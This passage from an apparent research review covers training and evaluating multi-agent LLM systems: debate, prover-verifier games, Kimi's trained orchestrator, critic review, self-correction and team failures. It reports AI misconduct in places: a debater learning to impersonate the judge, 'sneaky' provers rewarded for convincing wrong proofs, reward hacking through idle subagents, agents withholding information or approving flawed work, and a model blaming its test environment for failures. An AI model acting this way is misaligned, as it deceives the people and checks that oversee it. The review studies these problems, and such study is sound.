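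Kenton and colleagues found instead that debates with an untrained critic did no better than their baseline, and they take this as evidence that the critic must learn alongside the generator. Sampling and training probably differ here because sampling can choose only from what a model already writes. Training can teach the generator a trick it would almost never have produced otherwise, such as impersonating the judge, which it can then repeat on every problem. A fixed critic can't adapt to such a trick, which the Arcadia researchers also name as a limit of their method.

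### Two earlier experiments

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear success in training debaters. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model argued for assigned answers to questions about a story the judge couldn't read. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such gain.

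Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge arguments side by side from two consultants who had not read each other's. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. Much of debate's benefit may therefore have come from the judge seeing a case for both answers, rather than from the debaters' replies to each other. The experiment measured whether the judge chose correctly between two given answers, so it doesn't show whether training makes a model produce better answers of its own, which the 2026 studies measured.

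Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained the judge as well. A large model, the prover, solved grade-school mathematics problems in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the judge, a much smaller model called the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, labelled as correct or incorrect, so that it learned from the tricks that had worked before.

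Over several rounds, later verifiers became harder to fool, and people found the helpful prover's solutions easier to check within a 45-second limit. A prover trained only to give right answers was more accurate, but its solutions became long and hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover's lower accuracy a "legibility tax". The method worked best when the verifier was much smaller than the prover. When they were the same size, the verifier did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

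The prover–verifier method needs known correct answers during training, while the DeepMind method was designed for tasks without them. Because the DeepMind judge was not trained, it depended on the critic to expose every new trick and did not learn to resist the critic.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. The solver therefore doesn't have to trade accuracy for clarity. A sneaky translator defends wrong answers, and the program gives it the correct answer so that it can avoid defending that one.

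### Training a lead agent to delegate

People wrote the rules for delegation in the hand-built teams described earlier. Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, instead trained an orchestrator to decide when to delegate and how to divide a task. According to the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the orchestrator can start subagents, which are copies of earlier versions of the model. Their weights stay fixed, and only the orchestrator learns. Its reward has three parts:

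r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures whether the team solved the task. When training used only this term, the orchestrator often did everything alone because it had never learned to use subagents well. The first term therefore rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents. To discourage reward hacking, in which the orchestrator could start dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do, r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depended only on whether the team solved the task.

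Moonshot also limited the time a team could take, which it measured in "critical steps". In each stage, the program adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,ₜ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ)

Suppose the joinery firm's orchestrator spends one step dividing the ledger, three workers take 30 steps each and the fourth takes 90. The stage counts as 91 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the same 180 steps of work evenly, each worker takes 45 and the stage counts as 46. Adding workers lowers the count only if it shortens the slowest part. The training tasks included broad searches and long documents that one agent would struggle to finish within its limit, but the prompts included no instruction to work in parallel.

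On broad searches, the team's F1 score was 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent. F1 combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of correct items found. The team was also up to 4.5 times faster. Kimi's announcement reports an 80% reduction in total running time in internal tests.

These figures do not show that delegation uses computing power more efficiently. Ten workers that each take 50 steps in parallel count as 50 critical steps, the same as one worker that takes 50, although they do ten times as much work. Some of the gain in F1 may come from that extra work. The comparison with a single agent also doesn't separate the effect of training the orchestrator from the effect of having subagents.

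The next model, Kimi K2.6, can direct up to 300 subagents over as many as 4,000 steps, according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), describes K2.5 as the best-documented industrial example of a trained orchestrator but notes that Moonshot has not published enough for others to reproduce the training.

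An outside test suggests that running many agents at once doesn't guarantee a faster result. When Gao and colleagues compared orchestrators on SwarmBench, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer but saved at least as much time relative to doing the same work in sequence.

Later work trains smaller orchestrators. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) uses four rewards: one for a correct answer, one for commands in a valid format, one for parallel calls and varied combinations of tools, and one for efficiency. The last two can conflict, because an extra call may earn credit for variety but lengthen the run.

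### Which agent deserves the credit?

A team often receives only one reward, at the end of the task, and the training algorithm has to determine which decisions led to it. This is called the credit assignment problem. If the ledger team misses the double payment because the orchestrator never asked for lists of invoices, a penalty shared by the whole team would also discourage the workers' correct checks.

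Moonshot avoided much of the problem by keeping the subagents fixed. Their reports are just information the orchestrator receives, so training has to assign credit only to the orchestrator's decisions. But the subagents can't learn to write reports that suit the orchestrator.

The DeepMind experiment trained both roles but examined one turn at a time. The program picks a turn at random and generates several versions of it, keeping everything before it fixed. It plays each version to the end and compares the rewards. Because all the versions start from the same point, differences in reward come from the chosen turn and from chance in the turns that follow.

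Judging decisions one at a time can miss changes that help only in combination. Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, study an orchestrator that chooses which worker to call and which earlier outputs that worker may read. The orchestrator's objective is the task reward minus the cost of the calls. Suppose it could ask the March worker for a list of invoices and let the September worker read that list. Requesting the list without letting anyone read it only adds cost, and permission to read it is useless if the list doesn't exist. Making both changes would catch the double payment.

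The mathematics shows what separate credit leaves out. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be how many times more likely training makes each of two choices. The change in the probability of making both, relative to its old value, is

ρ₁ρ₂ − 1 = (ρ₁ − 1) + (ρ₂ − 1) + (ρ₁ − 1)(ρ₂ − 1)

If each choice becomes 1.5 times as likely, the pair becomes 2.25 times as likely, an increase of 1.25. The first two terms account for 1.0 of this and the interaction for the remaining 0.25. Standard methods keep only the terms for single decisions, which is accurate for very small changes but less so for larger ones or for tasks with many decisions. Liu and Xiong prove that ignoring interactions can lose half the possible gain.

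Their method also credits pairs of decisions, and accepts a change only if fresh trials show with high confidence that it helps. They compared it with 15 other systems on long versions of five tests of mathematics, reading and programming, all with the same 7-billion-parameter worker model. It matched the accuracy of the best system on each test while using fewer tokens. Without the credit for pairs, accuracy on the two programming tests fell by 7 to 17 points.

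The amount of training data a team needs also depends on how the parts of its task are linked. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (Su and Wu, 2026) compares one model that learns to write a whole answer with a series of specialised models that each learn to write one part. If the reward for each part depends only on that part, the hardest part mainly determines how much data the team needs. If later parts depend on earlier ones, the amount depends on the difficulties of all the parts added together.

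As a simplified example, suppose three parts of a task need 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 practice runs. If the parts are independent, one set of about 5,000 runs can train all three models, since every run gives each model practice at its own part. If the parts depend on one another, the number of runs needed grows with the total, 8,000. Dependence therefore reduces the team's advantage over the single model and can remove it. These are theoretical bounds for models with separate trainable weights, so they don't directly describe a team like Kimi's, in which only the orchestrator learns.

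Su and Wu also consider what happens if designers reward the parts as though they were independent when they are not. Doing so can still save data if the mismatch is small enough, but the agents then learn a slightly different task. If the joinery firm rewarded each worker only for errors within its own quarter, training would be simpler, but no worker would gain anything by reporting the March payment.

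## Can a second agent catch the first one's mistakes?

A second agent often catches mistakes, but it also objects to correct work, and revising that work can lower accuracy. Review is most dependable when an answer is much easier to check than to find, or when a test or proof checker determines the final verdict. Reviewers built on different models find partly different faults, though it's unclear how much of their value comes from being different rather than better.

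### The loop and its reviewers

Most review systems use the writer-and-critic loop from the ledger example: draft, critique, revise. The reviewer can be:

- the same agent, which still has its earlier reasoning in its context
- a fresh copy of the same model, which starts with an empty context and sees only the draft
- a different model, whose training and blind spots may differ from the writer's
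- an external check, such as a set of tests or a proof checker.

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without outside information. This needs no second agent, so it is a natural baseline for systems that use one. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, almost all of debate's benefit came from the critic's first statement, so exchanges between a critic and the model it reviews may not need many rounds.

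### How many objections are justified?

Suppose a writer answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A critic flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Right answers | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The critic is seven times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one, but only 14 of its 22 flags (64%) are justified. Of the 78 answers it doesn't flag, 92% are right. The critic is already useful if a person checks every flagged answer.

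If the writer revises the flagged answers itself, the result depends on how it responds to criticism. A writer that corrects half of the 14 wrong answers and spoils a quarter of the 8 right ones gains 7 correct answers and loses 2, which raises accuracy to 85%. A more compliant writer might correct only a fifth of the wrong answers and spoil half of the right ones. It would gain 2.8 correct answers and lose 4 on average, and accuracy would fall to 78.8%.

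In general, let p be the share of answers that are right at the start, t the share of wrong answers that the critic flags, and f the share of right answers that it flags. Let s be the share of flagged wrong answers that the writer corrects, and d the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. Revision changes accuracy by

(1 − p)ts − pfd

False alarms therefore matter more as the writer improves. If 95 of the 100 answers are initially right, the same critic raises 13 flags on average, of which only 27% are justified. Even the more careful writer's accuracy would then fall slightly, from 95% to 94.4%. Training a critic to win arguments can make this worse. The critic in the DeepMind experiment rarely conceded by the end of its training.

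One remedy is to check each proposed change before accepting it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a condition for this to work. As in the earlier model of discussion, let a be the probability that a wrong answer becomes right in a round, and b the probability that a right one becomes wrong. A check accepts a share y of the helpful changes and a share z of the harmful ones. Accuracy then rises only if

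z < (a/b) × ((1 − p)/p) × y

For the compliant writer, a is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and b is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the check accepts 90% of helpful changes, revision raises accuracy as long as the check accepts fewer than 63% of harmful ones, which is an easy standard to meet. With a writer that is right 95% of the time, the limit drops to 13%. A check that never accepts a harmful change can't lower accuracy, which is the main attraction of external checks. For a fair comparison, though, the single agent must have the same check.

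### Models that correct themselves

Two methods from 2023 popularized the loop of feedback and revision. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) describes Self-Refine as a method in which one model gives feedback on its own answer and revises it over several passes. Reflexion has the agent attempt a task, receive a signal such as a failed test, and write itself a note for the next attempt. It can therefore use evidence from outside the model instead of relying on the model's own opinion, as Self-Refine does.

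Later in 2023, Huang and others found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) recounts a further criticism, that some of the reported gains had depended on the correct answers. If a program uses the correct answers to decide which responses need revision, the writer is never asked to revise a right one and so cannot spoil it, which makes f zero in the formula.

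More recent results are less discouraging. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark, found that self-correction and correction with outside resources both improved performance, the latter more steadily. But *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some leading models still struggle to correct themselves, partly because their checks are unreliable.

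Stav and colleagues tested five models on several kinds of task, including SAT, BBEH and HLE. In SAT, the model must set a list of variables to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning problems, and HLE is Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives the share of all questions on which a second look corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong. The BBEH and HLE columns cover only multiple-choice questions.

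| Model | SAT: corrected / spoiled | BBEH: corrected / spoiled | HLE: corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% / 2.1% | 8.5% / 9.8% | 9.0% / 6.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% / 0% | 12.8% / 13.3% | 11.0% / 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% / 0.4% | 7.0% / 3.3% | 15.0% / 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% / 0.4% | 15.5% / 9.8% | 15.5% / 8.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0% / 0% | 4.0% / 2.9% | 10.6% / 9.3% |

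On SAT, Mistral's accuracy rose from 35% to 65% and Gemini Pro's from 97% to 100%. On the multiple-choice questions, the models changed many answers from wrong to right and many from right to wrong, and some of the corrections may have been lucky guesses. The baseline was always a single answer rather than a vote, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

A model can also revise too easily. In Codenames, a word game with no single right clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

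### When checking is easier than producing

SAT suits self-correction because finding a solution can require a long search, while checking one only requires going through the conditions. A failed condition shows that the answer is wrong and where to look for the error. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easily the answers to each type of BBEH problem could be checked. The gains from self-correction tended to be larger for the types rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65).

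The advantage disappears when the reviewer has to repeat the work. If the joinery firm's writer reports that entry 88 should read £1,540, not £1,450, a critic can check this against one invoice. But if the report leaves out the double payment of invoice 3071, nothing in the draft points to it, and the critic must go through the ledger again to find it. Checking is also no easier when there is no clear test of what is right, as with the roof in entry 590.

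Finding a fault and fixing it are separate abilities too. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which tested older models, found that a Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1% of them when asked to try again. When it was also given its own hints about where the error was, it corrected only 12.8%, presumably because many of the hints were wrong. The most accurate model in the study, from DeepSeek, corrected the smallest share of its errors (16.7%). It may not be worse at correction, though, because it was right 94% of the time and its few errors were probably on the hardest problems.

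An agent's earlier reasoning can make its mistakes harder to correct. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models continue their reasoning from either before or after their first mistake. They reached the right answer two to four times as often when the mistake was no longer in the context. This supports using a reviewer with a fresh context, or at least deleting the faulty reasoning before trying again.

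### A fresh copy or a different model?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. The reviewers were Opus, in the original session or a new one, and three models from Google and OpenAI. A program compared their findings with the list of planted errors.

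In the table, precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. F1 combines the two. All reviewers except those in the original session saw only the finished work.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Opus, same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
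| Opus, new session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

Only the second review in the same session differed significantly from the fresh copy's, and it was worse. So neither clearing the context nor using a different model for a single review had a clear benefit. Every reviewer had trouble finding missing functions. The fresh copy found 19% of them, compared with 48% of factual errors.

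Two reviews caught more errors when they came from different models. One review by a fresh copy and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by fresh copies found 42.7%. The fresh copy found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, but only 35 were found by both. This fits the earlier evidence that different models share many but not all of their errors.

However, GPT-5.4 may just be a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that adding GPT-5.4 helped, but not that it helped because it differs from the writer.

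The main result also comes from one of the better sets of reviews. The mixed pair found 45% to 57% of the errors and two fresh copies found 30% to 43%, depending on which runs Song paired. The records of the Opus reviews are unverified because the program did not keep the model's original output. Many of those reviews were in English, but the matching program looked for Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted the errors the fresh copy found.

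A similar uncertainty affects *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), which made a small Qwen model forget well-known algorithms and then tested whether it could rediscover them. The model succeeded in 20.5% of attempts with no verifier feedback, 30.1% with itself as verifier, and 36.6% with the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash as verifier. Without feedback, its responses became shorter from round to round, and it sometimes gave up or attributed its failures to the test environment. Part of the verifier's value was therefore that it kept the model working on the problem.

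### False alarms in code review

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) was an early model trained specifically to review code. People inserted bugs into programs and rated models' critiques. The trained critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

False alarms were still common in Song's 2026 experiment. On the code, 53% of the fresh copy's findings did not match a planted error, compared with 64% for GPT-5.4, which in this comparison also saw the original request. These figures are upper limits, because any real fault that nobody had planted also counted as a false alarm. The fresh copy had a higher F1 score on the code (40.7% against 37.2%), but GPT-5.4 scored much higher on the tutorials (42.1% against 24.5%).

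Reviews by a different model also brought a new kind of false alarm, in which the reviewer seemed to rely on its own outdated or incomplete knowledge. These made up at least 9% of the false alarms from the Google and OpenAI models. Most often, the reviewer objected that a tool or feature didn't exist. A programmer can't easily use the reviewers' severity ratings to pick out the correct findings, because these reviewers labelled 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of their false alarms.

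### Does a copy favour its own work?

Several studies have reported that models acting as judges prefer their own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, largely because those answers were better. The judges preferred their own wrong answer to a right one mainly on questions they were not good at answering.

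Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, asked whether even this is self-preference. A judge that can't answer a question may struggle to recognise the right answer, no matter who wrote the wrong one. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much the judge's vote changed.

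On questions about a text, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers a slightly lower probability than other models'. But Gemma 2 9B showed a strong preference for its own answers on general requests, with a difference of 22.9 points. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies with this control, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

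A copy may therefore be a weak reviewer mainly because it has the same gaps in knowledge as the writer. Hiding the writer's identity wouldn't fix that. It's also unclear whether longer reasoning would help. The 2025 study found that harmful self-preference fell when judges reasoned at length before deciding, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this when they applied their control.

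Anchan and Sen model shared errors by reducing the reviewer's recall from q to q(1 − ρ), where ρ measures how strongly its failures depend on the writer's. If ρ is 0.4, the critic in the worked example would flag 42% of the wrong answers instead of 70%. With the same eight false alarms, only about half of its flags would be justified. The formula is assumed rather than measured, but it shows how a critic that performs well on other writers' mistakes could be much less useful when reviewing a copy of itself.

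### Products that combine two companies' models

Microsoft and GitHub both sell tools in which one company's model reviews the work of another company's model. Microsoft's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, March 2026) describes Critique, a feature for writing research reports that uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI. One model plans the research and writes a draft, and the other checks the sources, looks for gaps and produces an improved version.

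On 100 research tasks, Critique scored higher than Microsoft's single-model version in breadth and depth (by 3.33 points), presentation (3.04) and factual accuracy (2.58). The comparison doesn't include a second pass by the same model, so the gain could come from the extra pass itself. The reviewer also rewrites the report, which makes it partly a second author. The grader, GPT-5.2, is not ideal because it was made by OpenAI, whose models are part of the system.

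In April 2026, GitHub added a reviewer called Rubber Duck to its command-line programming tool. When a Claude model does the work, GPT-5.4 reviews it at points where a mistake could have serious consequences, such as after the agent drafts a plan or finishes a complicated change. In one project, Rubber Duck found a loop that overwrote the same entry on each pass, which would have silently dropped three of four categories from every search. In May, GitHub (2026) added an option for Claude to review the work of GPT models.

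With Rubber Duck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the gap between itself and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. GitHub doesn't give the size of that gap. On problems that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, the score rose by 3.8%. Here too, nobody tested a second Claude as the reviewer, so we can't tell whether it mattered that the reviewer came from a different company.

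### Checks that don't depend on opinion

An external check can reject a wrong answer and explain what is wrong with it. *VERITAS* (2026) separates these two functions in a system whose agents search for mathematical proofs in Lean. When the researchers hid the rejected attempts and Lean's error messages from the agent that proposes the next step, the system proved four fewer theorems with Claude Haiku 5.5 and five fewer with GPT-6 Luna, even though Lean still rejected every invalid step.

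The loss is small compared with the search's total contribution of 37 theorems with one model and 53 with the other. Most of those came from the first round, and later rounds, which continued from steps Lean had confirmed, added 8 and 13. A critic agent in the same system lowered the cost of the search by 29% and 21%. Because Lean checks the proofs, a critic's mistakes can waste money but can't get a false proof accepted.

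An external check can catch only the errors it tests for. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests leave out. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a written statement, but not that the statement is what the mathematician meant.

### Two research systems built on review

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in 2025, proposes scientific hypotheses. One agent generates them, another reviews them for flaws and novelty, and a third runs a tournament in which pairs of hypotheses compete in simulated debates. Each hypothesis gains or loses rating points, as in chess, and other agents improve the leading ones. The ratings come from the models themselves, so a hypothesis with a rising rating may still be false and has to be tested in a laboratory.

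Google DeepMind's Aletheia works on mathematics in ordinary language, without a proof checker. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three agents, which are all based on the same Gemini model. A Generator writes a solution and a Verifier examines it. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the Verifier can accept the solution or send it to a Reviser for minor fixes. This continues until the Verifier approves a solution or the system runs out of attempts. If it runs out, the system can report that it failed.

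Feng and colleagues separated the Verifier because, when the model was shown a solution without the reasoning behind it, it found flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is. Another possible reason is that training rewards a model for guessing.

To see what the loop adds, they compared Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think, which uses the same underlying model and explores several ideas in parallel but lacks the three-agent loop. On 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, Aletheia scored 93% without tools, more than Deep Think achieved with any amount of computing they tried. Aletheia also did better on a set of doctoral-level exercises, although it answered fewer than 60% of them. More than 82% of its answers were right.

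A second comparison used 13 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Deep Think solved 8 of them with about twice as much computing per problem. But Feng and colleagues chose these 13 because Aletheia had already solved them, so Deep Think could at best have tied. Deep Think might have solved other problems that Aletheia couldn't. Aletheia also relies on web search for research problems, so this comparison doesn't isolate the Verifier's effect as well as the Olympiad one.

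The full Erdős trial shows how much a reviewer can miss. Aletheia attempted 700 problems and returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them and found that 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a version of the question that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. Only 13 correctly answered the intended question, and some of those answers were already in the literature.

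The Verifier may still have rejected most of the wrong solutions. The study doesn't report how many of the rejected solutions were right, but suppose for illustration that 70 of the 700 attempts were correct, and that the Verifier accepted 90% of the correct ones and 22% of the wrong ones. It would have passed 63 correct solutions and 139 wrong ones, close to the actual result. When most attempts fail, a reviewer can reject nearly four out of five wrong answers and still approve more wrong ones than right ones.

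Results improved with later versions of the model. In February 2026, two runs of Aletheia attempted ten research problems whose solutions were not yet public. Both runs returned solutions to the same six problems. Most of the experts consulted judged four of the six solutions correct in one run and five in the other.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) tested a version of another mathematics system in which the agents judged their own work, using the verifier's instructions, with no separate verifier. They reported solving seven of ten problems, but a fresh verifier later rejected one of the seven. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than those in the early self-correction studies. One false success among seven is too little evidence to estimate how often they would approve a faulty proof.

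## Why do teams fail when every agent is trying to help?

Cooperative teams often fail because agents don't mention useful facts, misjudge what the others are doing, or compromise with a member who knows better instead of deferring to them. Better prompts have usually helped only a little. Some changes to how a team works have helped more, but researchers have tested few of them thoroughly.

A team can fail even when every agent does its own job well, as the joinery firm's team did when it missed the double payment. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that combining agents can make their existing faults more or less common, and can also create faults that none of them has alone.

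### Fourteen kinds of failure

The best-known catalogue of both kinds comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected 1,642 traces, or full records of runs, from seven multi-agent frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. The labelling had three stages:

1. Human experts read about 150 traces closely and described what went wrong, without a fixed list of categories.
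2. Annotators labelled the same traces separately, compared their labels and revised the definitions until they largely agreed. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.
3. A language model, OpenAI's o1, applied the finished definitions to the full collection. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.77.

The result was 14 failure modes in three groups. The percentages are shares of all the failures found, so they don't show how often a team fails.

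| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating a step (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
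| Verification (24%) | Approving wrong work (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

In one trace, a phone agent found out what format a username needed but never told the supervisor agent, which didn't ask. The login attempts kept failing, and the task failed too. In another, ChatDev's agents approved a chess program after superficial checks, although it had bugs that anyone playing a game would have noticed.

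Many of the 14 modes can also affect a single agent. Only three clearly concern communication between agents (not asking another agent for information, ignoring what it says and withholding information from it), and they make up less than 10% of the failures. The study didn't test a single agent on the same tasks, so we can't tell how many of the other failures the team structure caused.

The labels also depend on judgement. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several model judges the same final responses and correct answers, and found that the judges could disagree about what had caused a failure.

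*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to newer models. A judge found approval of wrong work in 66% of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. We can't conclude from this that bad checking caused the failures, because a run that ends in a wrong answer will often include an agent approving it. The overall shares in the paper are identical to those of Cemri and colleagues, so they can't count as an independent replication.

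A few forecasting cases show the same kinds of failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, a correct minority view disappeared after the agents criticised one another's forecasts.

Cemri and colleagues tried two kinds of repair, changing the agents' instructions and changing how the team was organised. On a set of programming tasks, clearer role instructions raised ChatDev's success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%. The rate reached 40.6% when the team had to keep revising until a lead agent confirmed that every review had been dealt with or the rounds ran out. These rates would fit 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks, too few tasks to rule out chance. With AG2, another framework, a prompt that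 asked for verification raised the success rate on mathematics problems by about five percentage points. A new division of roles helped nearly as much with GPT-4o but hardly at all with GPT-4.

### Facts that only one member has

Withheld information is rare in that catalogue, perhaps because a reader of the trace can't easily notice what an agent left out. Experimenters can measure it by deciding in advance who knows what, as Stasser and Titus did with people in 1985. In this kind of test, which psychologists call a hidden profile task, everyone in the group receives the same facts favouring a wrong option, and each member also receives facts that the others lack. The right option becomes clear only when the members pool the facts they don't share.

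A 2012 meta-analysis, which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, found that human groups talked far more about facts everyone had than about facts only one member had. Groups whose facts were split among members were also less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the facts.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a set of 65 such tasks called HiddenBench. In one, four agents choose between three places of refuge. All of them know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the hill's walking trails. Each agent has one further fact:

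- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway up to North Hill. As in the coin-toss example, a fact can look unimportant until someone combines it with another. The agents also don't know that their information differs, so none has an obvious reason to ask.

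Li and colleagues gave three tasks of this kind to groups of people and to groups of GPT-4.1 agents:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about half of the gap for people but less than a third for GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 did the task better than people when it had every fact.

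Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups whose members each had only some of the facts scored 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts scored 80.7%. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write most of the tasks and kept only those it could solve with all the facts but not with some of them. This selection partly explains the low scores before discussion, but not the low scores after it. Larger groups did worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did better than most models, but neither larger models nor those that reasoned better alone were reliably better in groups.

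Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found an even larger gap with Llama 3.1 8B. Five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. They all saw the same four criteria, which favoured a decoy. Each also saw two of six further criteria, which favoured the right candidate. One agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. The five agents discussing it were right 18.2% of the time and used 23,604 tokens. Guessing would have scored 25%, and discussion with irrelevant messages from other questions scored 24.8%.

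All five agents mentioned both of their private criteria on only 6% of questions. This is a demanding standard because it requires ten separate mentions. If each were 62% likely and independent of the rest, all ten would happen less than 1% of the time. The standard was also stricter than necessary, because only six of the ten criteria were different, and the group could sometimes have learned all six without every agent reporting everything.

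The agents also reinforced one another's first impressions. About 79% of first answers named the decoy. When an agent and its four peers all named it, the agent changed its answer only 4.4% of the time after reading their real messages, compared with 63% after reading irrelevant ones. Real discussion therefore did worse than irrelevant messages partly because agents took their peers' agreement on the wrong answer as confirmation.

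That result came from one small model. In a smaller trial with 50 questions, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% with all the evidence and 0% when the evidence was split among agents. 94% of its writing was private reasoning, which may have left little for the other agents to read. On HiddenBench, larger models had the same problem, though usually less severely.

Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes tests by NTT Research that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent saw one part of a flag, and the group had to work out the country. Accuracy rose as the group grew to 16 agents, then levelled off and fell as it grew further, up to 128. In one run, 16 agents agreed on the right country, while 64 split between two answers. More agents provided more evidence about the flag but also more support for rival interpretations. The best group size would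 probably differ for another task.

### Getting agents to share what they know

Sharing more information doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) cites experiments in which a language model acted as facilitator for groups of people. The groups shared more information, but their final decisions did not improve.

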